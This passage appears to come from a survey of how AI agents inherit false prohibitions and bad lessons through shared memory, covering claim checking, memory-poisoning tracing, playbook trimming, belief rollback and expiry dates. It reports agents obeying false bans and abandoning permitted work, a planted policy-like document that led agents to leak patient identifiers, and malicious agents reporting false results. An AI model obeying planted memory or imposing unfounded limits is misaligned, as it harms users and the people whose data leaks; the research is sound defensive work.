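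*How Slack didn't turn on DNSSEC*, a message to an internet engineering mailing list, reports that a bug in Amazon's DNS service caused the failures that made Slack reverse its DNSSEC rollout. One of Slack's DNS entries had IPv4 addresses but no IPv6 addresses. When a resolver asked for an IPv6 address, Amazon's service wrongly replied that the name had no records of any type. Google's public resolver reuses such denials to answer later queries, so lookups through it then failed. Huque (2022) attributes the error to an incorrect list of record types and reports that Amazon's service no longer has the bug.

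The signature showed who issued the denial but not whether it was true, and nothing prompted the resolvers that trusted it to query again.

### Claims in plain language

Notes such as "bulk export fails" rarely come with steps that a program can check. An agent has to compare the claim with whatever else it can see or already knows. The three levels of claims that Park and colleagues propose depend on what the agent has for this comparison. If S is the set of files in front of the agent and K is the model's own knowledge, the level of a claim c is

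L(c; S, K) is 1 if S settles c, 2 if S does not settle c but K is enough to judge it, and 3 otherwise.

| What could refute the claim | How often agents accepted false claims |
|---|---|
| Files the agent can read (level 1) | Almost never |
| The model's own knowledge (level 2) | Depends on the model |
| Running the software or inspecting its exact version (level 3) | Almost always |

The level depends on the reader as well as the claim. One false claim about the database program Redis misled an earlier model, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it based on its knowledge of how that part of Redis worked. The level also depends on whether the reader has access to files. In one practice challenge, every model accepted a false claim when the researchers supplied the write-up directly, but an agent working through the same challenge with tools found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it.

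Better models can therefore move some claims from level 3 to level 2, but a model that knows nothing about a piece of software has to run it to find out how it behaves. None of the agents tried to run the software or checked its exact version, even though they had tools in the full-task runs. Part of the near-total acceptance at level 3 may come from agents that didn't test claims they could have tested. This fits the earlier evidence that agents often don't read the source of a prohibition when they could request it.

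The instruction to separate verified claims from unverified ones worked on level 3 claims, but it didn't show the agents whether those claims were true. Without source code to consult, an agent can only become more cautious, and a more cautious agent might obey a false prohibition. Park and colleagues measured how often agents accepted false claims, so the test doesn't show how many true warnings the agents would have disregarded.

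Retrieving several documents also substantially reduced acceptance of a false one when a correct one was available. It didn't help when no correct document existed, which is common just after someone discovers a new flaw. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent seek more evidence or ask a person before acting on a plan that rests mainly on one claim it can't check. They acknowledge that restricting agents to established sources would be safer but would make the agents less useful for new problems.

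### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

A memory system can at least give readers the evidence the writer had. Lee and colleagues built one called WikiTrace, which links each lesson to the full log of the original run and a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons and has instructions to open the source when a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

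The researchers compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same lessons but no access to their sources. They also counted regressions, meaning failures on tasks the agent usually solves without memory.

| Measure | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on eight sets of tasks | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Regressions, all lessons | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Regressions, lessons from failed runs only, crafting game | not reported | 9.3% | 7.1% |
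| Regressions, lessons from failed runs only, science experiments | not reported | 9.4% | 8.9% |

Even without memory, a rerun fails on 9.7% of these tasks by chance, so some regressions are not caused by lessons. A judge model attributed 26 regressions to wrong or misapplied lessons when the agent had only the lessons, and 13 when it also had the sources. The evidence for lessons from failed runs is weaker, since the difference on the science experiments is about one failure in 213 trials.

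Access to the sources may not explain the whole improvement. WikiTrace also did better in runs where the agent opened no source. The agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instructions may have made it more selective.

In three text-based environments, Lee and colleagues found that agents opened sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Sources helped most when something had gone wrong, such as a failed action. Doubt about a lesson accounted for only about 8% of the times agents opened a source. This makes false prohibitions harder to correct, because an agent that obeys one may never meet an error that prompts it to check the source. The instruction to check lessons from failed runs should help if agents follow it.

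The link also doesn't verify the lesson. The log behind the note about bulk export would show a timeout, and perhaps a message that the server was restarting. An agent that read it could correct "bulk export fails" to "bulk export failed during a restart." But the log can't show whether bulk export works now that the server is up. A malicious agent's log is even less useful if it consists mainly of the agent's own statements. In Ahn and Chang's experiments, the stored transcript itself misled the team. Receivers can rely more on tool output that a trusted program recorded than on an agent's account of it.

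### Which claims allow a proof, and which only a test

A negative claim can be proved when the rules or list it refers to are complete and available to the receiver. A SAT solver can prove that a formula has no solution, and a domain's owner can prove that a name is missing from its list. If an agent reports that a setting appears nowhere in a configuration file, another agent can check this by searching the file. These proofs are reliable only to the extent that the formula, list or file is accurate.

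Claims about how a working system behaves can be tested but not proved. For example, one successful bulk export refutes the claim that bulk export never works, but no number of failures proves it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Ten failures in a row are less than 5% likely if the export works at least 26% of the time, and thirty are less than 5% likely if it works at least 10% of the time. Neither figure holds if the failures share a cause.

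A useful failure note of this kind therefore includes a test the next agent can repeat, with the exact command, software version and server state. That agent could then run a small export and lose only a minute if the warning is right. This tests the fact behind the prohibition, unlike a check for overbroad wording.

Receivers can't check some claims directly, or can't do so quickly or safely. If a reviewer says that a company hid a fault, a receiver can't rerun the event. An agent could in principle test whether discounts drive away long-term customers, but the answer would take months and depend on many other factors. And an agent shouldn't test a warning that a command deletes the database by running it on the real one. For such claims, receivers have to rely on the source's record, independent support and clear limits on where the claim applies.

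Developers can move some claims out of this last group. A disposable copy of the database would let an agent test the deletion command safely. If a software registry marked abandoned packages, an agent could look up whether a rival's claim was true.

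## Testing old prohibitions again and removing false ones

Agents that can test a warning safely still have to decide how often to test it, because every test of a correct warning wastes a task. In the earlier example, ten agents have 1,000 tasks each, option A is banned, and the alternative, option B, succeeds 60% of the time. If the agents ignore the ban on a random 1% of tasks, the group gets 100 trials of A.

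If A really succeeds 80% of the time, 100 trials make it clear that the note is wrong, because an option no better than B would match A's roughly 80 successes less than once in 10,000 times. The group also gains about 20 successes compared with using B. If the note is right and A succeeds only 30% of the time, the trials produce about 30 successes instead of the 60 that B would have produced.

The group would lose 2,000 successes over its next 10,000 tasks by leaving a false ban in place. The test is therefore worth running if the chance that the ban is false is above about 1.5%. A smaller test is often enough. If A's success rate can only be 80% or 30%, the group can try A 20 times and lift the ban if at least 12 trials succeed. It will be wrong at most about 1% of the time, and it will lose about six successes by testing a correct ban.

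The agents have to pool their results because one agent's trials are too few to be reliable. Ten trials of A would yield about eight successes, but an option no better than B would yield eight or more about one time in six. The agents also have to choose the test tasks at random, because an agent that tries A only after B has failed will test it on the hardest tasks and underestimate it.

This reasoning fails when one trial can do irreversible harm. If each trial has a 1% chance of wiping the database, 100 trials have about a 63% chance of wiping it at least once. In such cases, the agents need a disposable copy of the database, or evidence that doesn't require a trial.

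It also fails when malicious agents report false results. If three of the ten agents report ten failures each, A has only 56 successes in 100 reported trials, which is below B's rate, so the ban stays. One liar can keep the ban in place if the store accepts any number of trials from each agent, because 100 invented failures would lower A's rate to 72 in 190, or 38%. Liars can also get the ban on a bad option lifted. If five of the ten agents report only successes, an option that works 30% of the time would appear to work 65% of the time. The store can reduce both risks by counting the same number of trials from each agent and taking the median of their success rates, provided that most of the agents are honest.

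### Leaving lessons out at random

A system can test a prohibition by hiding it from some agents, so that none of them has to disobey it. Agents that don't see the note about bulk export will probably run the export. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test a playbook, a list of lessons that an agent writes after its tasks and reads before later ones.

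Their method sorts the lessons into eight blocks by topic. The agent then works through practice tasks, and before each one the program includes or omits every block with equal probability. The effect of block j is

θ<sub>j</sub> = E[y | z<sub>j</sub> = 1] − E[y | z<sub>j</sub> = 0],

where y is the score on a task and z<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the agent saw the block and 0 if it didn't. Because the program chooses the blocks independently, the same practice runs measure all eight effects at once.

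With 600 pass-or-fail runs, the standard error of an estimated effect can reach about four percentage points. A single lesson rarely changes average success by that much, so the method tests blocks of lessons.

The program keeps the blocks with positive effects, up to 40% of the playbook's length. Pham and colleagues also had the agent write three playbooks, each with the training tasks in a different order, because the same procedure could produce a helpful playbook one time and a harmful one the next. They then used fresh practice runs to choose among the three full playbooks, the three trimmed ones and no playbook.

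They tested this with three language models on tasks in simulated apps, an online shop and a text-based household. Of the two memory systems, ACE never deletes a lesson, while Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its whole playbook after each batch of tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| What the agent sees | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
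| Whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons picked by the system's own records of usefulness | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Blocks with positive measured effects, from one playbook | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Best of three whole playbooks or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Best of three whole playbooks, three trimmed ones or none | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Most of the improvement came from writing several playbooks and choosing the best. Also trimming them added only half a point on average, but it helped a lot when every playbook was bad. In the worst setting, the agent scored 78.4 without a playbook and 31.2, 17.7 and 8.7 with the three untrimmed playbooks. With the same three trimmed, it scored 81.0, 70.2 and 77.6, so most of the harm came from lessons that trimming removed.

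### Harmful rules with good labels

The most harmful block in one of those playbooks told the agent to always supply an answer when it finished a task. Many of the tasks required no answer, and supplying one counted as an error. The agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks with the block in its prompt, compared with 37.5% without it.

After each run, ACE has a model label the lessons as helpful or harmful. The model had labeled one version of this rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. It had evidence that the agent had followed the rule, but not of how the same run would have gone without it. Across 81 blocks, the rank correlation between helpful labels and measured effects was only 0.21. When the feedback included which checks a task had failed, the model wrote no such rule.

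The rules closest to false prohibitions appeared in the online shop, where the smallest model wrote lessons that made it recheck products or abandon them. With one block of these lessons, it bought a product in 27.0% of runs, compared with 38.5% without the block, and its score fell by an estimated 12.8 points.

The labels on this block's lessons were mostly right, with 586 marking them as harmful and 133 as helpful. But when this model's shop playbooks were trimmed according to their labels, its average score was 29.5, worse than the 32.4 it scored with the full playbooks and the 43.8 with none. One reason may be that a second harmful block was mostly labeled helpful.

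Random omission needs practice tasks that resemble the real ones and have a measurable outcome. It can also miss a ban that matters only occasionally. If 2% of practice tasks need bulk export and the ban halves success on those, the average falls by at most one percentage point, well within the noise. A team that suspects this ban should test it on export tasks alone. It should hide safety warnings only in practice runs, since an agent that hasn't read a correct warning may do what it warns against.

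### Erasing one belief at a time

In the island experiments, Cloos and colleagues also tested individual beliefs. They compared agents that had spent 30 hours on the island with 13 beginners with empty memory files, giving every agent one hour for each goal. The notes usually helped. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the beginners. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, as did two of the beginners.

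When the goal was the tallest single tower, the groups did about equally well, but two experienced agents reached only four blocks, fewer than any beginner. The researchers therefore suspected that the notes contained false beliefs, and made the deletions described earlier. These helped Agent 7 build higher but made Agent 2 lose most of its towers.

A third deletion had mixed results. Agent 1 had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. Without this note, it needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. But when the goal was to place more objects there, it did better without the note, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable. A true lesson can therefore help on one task and hurt on another, so a team should test a note on several kinds of task before deleting it.

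Cloos and colleagues could recognize false beliefs because they had built the island themselves. The agents rarely deleted anything, and their files grew steadily throughout the 30 hours. In a shared store with thousands of notes, someone first has to find the note causing the problem.

### Finding the entry responsible

A fault that starts in memory can look like a fault in the model. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that write company reports using a shared store. They planted a document written like a compliance policy, and it led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid. In 64 cases with a confirmed violation, one method of analyzing the logs attributed the violation to the model every time. A second did so in half of the cases, and a third gave an ambiguous result in all of them. If an operator responded by retraining the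 model, the planted document would stay in the store and could mislead the model again.

Their alternative, Counterfactual Composition Testing, finds the entry by experiment:

1. Run the task several times and confirm that the violation occurs in most of the runs.
2. Remove the entry that agents retrieve most often, and run the task again.
3. If the violation still occurs, restore that entry and remove the next one.
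4. Stop at the first entry whose removal ends the violation.

The test found the planted document in 21 of 25 scenarios. The paper reports 87.5%, or 21 of 24, because it excludes one scenario in which the violation didn't recur and there was nothing to trace. In the remaining three, one model kept adding patient identifiers after the document was gone, which Ahad and colleagues attribute to clinical vocabulary accumulated in the store. The 25 scenarios came from only eight planted documents, so they are not independent tests.

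The procedure raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because the procedure stops at the first step if it finds no violation.

To trace a false prohibition on bulk export, the team would give an agent a job that needs the export tool, remove one note at a time, and check when the agent starts using the tool. This would show which note stopped the agent, but not whether the note was wrong, since removing a correct warning could have the same effect. The team would still have to retest the export.

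The procedure also fails if several notes make the same claim. With five notes against bulk export in the store, removing any one leaves four, so no single removal changes what the agent does. Ahad and colleagues suggest testing combinations of entries, but 20 notes have more than a million combinations. The team would often need fewer runs if it first removed every note about bulk export at once. If the agent then uses the tool, the team can put each note back alone to see whether it stops the agent. Five notes would need six rounds of runs.

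### Removing what rests on the claim

Deleting the original note doesn't delete the copies in other agents' reports, or the conclusions agents have drawn from it. The sales-database team may have written a guideline to copy rows one at a time and reserved several hours each night for copying. An agent that reads the guideline might write the deleted warning again.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which a brief network fault convinces an agent that a database has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and records that it is sending all traffic to another one. If an operator restores the database but does not change the agent's memory, the agent reads there that the database has crashed and shuts it down again.

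Their remedy is to record the evidence and earlier beliefs behind every new belief. For a belief b, let J<sub>b</sub>\* be everything it rests on, directly or through other beliefs. If p turns out to be false, the beliefs that descend from it are

Desc(p) = {b : p ∈ J<sub>b</sub>\*}.

The system deactivates p and everything in Desc(p). Some of those beliefs may have other support, so a model tries to derive each one again from the remaining evidence. The system restores a belief only if its derivation passes a check.

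He and Yu simulated five agents managing 100 small services and gave the agents false signs of database crashes. When He and Yu restored only the services, the agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per event, compared with 0.15 when they also rolled back the agents' beliefs. These figures come from a single recorded run without error margins, and He and Yu describe them as illustrative. They make the mechanism plausible but don't show how well it would work elsewhere.

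Rollback depends on complete records of what led to what, and agents are unreliable at keeping them. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, one model never named a shared belief it had relied on. Ahad and colleagues also point out that when an agent summarizes an outside document, the store may label the summary as internal and lose track of its origin.

The program could instead link each new note to every note in the agent's prompt at the time. That would catch nearly all the descendants, but it would also link many unrelated notes. A rollback would then deactivate too many notes, and the agents would have to derive a lot of them again.

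Even a complete rollback should keep a record that the team withdrew the warning about bulk export, and why. Without that record, the next agent that runs into a restart may write the same warning. The record would help that agent interpret the timeout correctly.

### Expiry dates

Tracing and rollback start only after someone suspects an error, and until then a bad rule can stay in place through a lot of successful work, as Noor and Jiang's overbroad security rule did. An expiry date forces a check without any suspicion. Suppose the ban on option A expires after every 1,000 tasks, and the agents then try A 20 times. If the ban is correct, each check loses the group about six successes. If it is false, the group loses about 200 successes before the first check, and that check will almost certainly lead the agents to drop the ban.

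If a ban is correct, checking it at fixed intervals would lose about 6,000 successes over a million tasks. The agents could instead double the interval each time a check confirms the ban, much as the gossip algorithms lengthen the block on a peer that keeps giving bad advice. They would then make nine checks in the first million tasks and lose about 54 successes. But if someone repaired option A just after one of the later checks, the group might not find out for hundreds of thousands of tasks.

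The right interval also depends on why the action failed. A server restart lasts minutes, but a missing feature may stay missing until the next version of the software. If the developers know the cause, they can have the store schedule a check for when the server comes back or the version changes, which is more precise than setting a date.

Copies of a warning should keep the date of the original observation, or agents that repeat the warning will keep renewing it. An expired warning should trigger a check instead of disappearing. Otherwise, an agent may run a deletion command that is still dangerous.

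### Blocked routes and when to reopen them

Some automated research systems record conditions for trying a failed approach again. Ren (2026), in *EULER*, describes a team of agents that tries to prove or refute mathematical conjectures by borrowing methods from other fields. Its ledger of failures has fields that would also suit the note about bulk export:

| Field in the ledger | A possible entry for the failed export |
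|---|---|
| What failed | One bulk export of the sales table |
| Smallest example of the failure | The command and its timeout message |
| Scope | This server, during a restart |
| Versions | The versions of the database and the export tool |
| How to check | Export ten rows |
| When to reopen | When the server reports that it is running |

An agent that reopens a route has to cite the earlier record and name what has changed. This requirement prevents the agent from repeating the same attempt under a new description, but lets it try again with a real improvement.

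One of the system's successes shows why the first field should be narrow. The agents were using exhaustive search to look for a counterexample to a conjecture about sequences. Their first program treated equal elements in different positions as the same element and failed a routine check. They numbered the positions, ran the search again and found a counterexample. A record that exhaustive search had failed would have discouraged agents from using the method that worked, while a record of the faulty encoding would have shown them what to fix. Ren's main comparisons test other parts of the system, so they don't show how much the ledger helps.

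A registry can also separate refuted routes from stuck ones. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used such a registry in a comparison system, with instructions they adapted from an OpenAI prompt for a mathematical problem. The registry marked routes as supported, blocked, falsified or redirected, and agents were told to reopen a blocked route when a materially new test or mechanism appeared.

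In their own system, Station, Du and Chung try to stop agents from abandoning routes too early. A supervising agent holds the others to a research direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, each experienced agent reviews its own work as if it were an outside expert. One of the eleven possible review prompts has the agent check whether it has declared a whole class of methods ineffective because of a single run. Without the supervisor and the reviews, the agents rediscovered 57.9% of a published paper's findings, down from 75.8%. Because Du and Chung removed the two together, the result doesn't show whether the prompt about single runs made a difference.

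Another of the prompts warns against the opposite waste, where agents spend time proving that methods widely thought to be futile really are futile. Reopening conditions help here too, because agents can leave a blocked route alone until something relevant changes. A program can check for conditions such as a new software version, but deciding whether a mechanism is materially new takes judgment, and a malicious agent could claim that almost anything is new. When a condition is met, agents should therefore run a small, safe test and keep the prohibition in force until the results are in.
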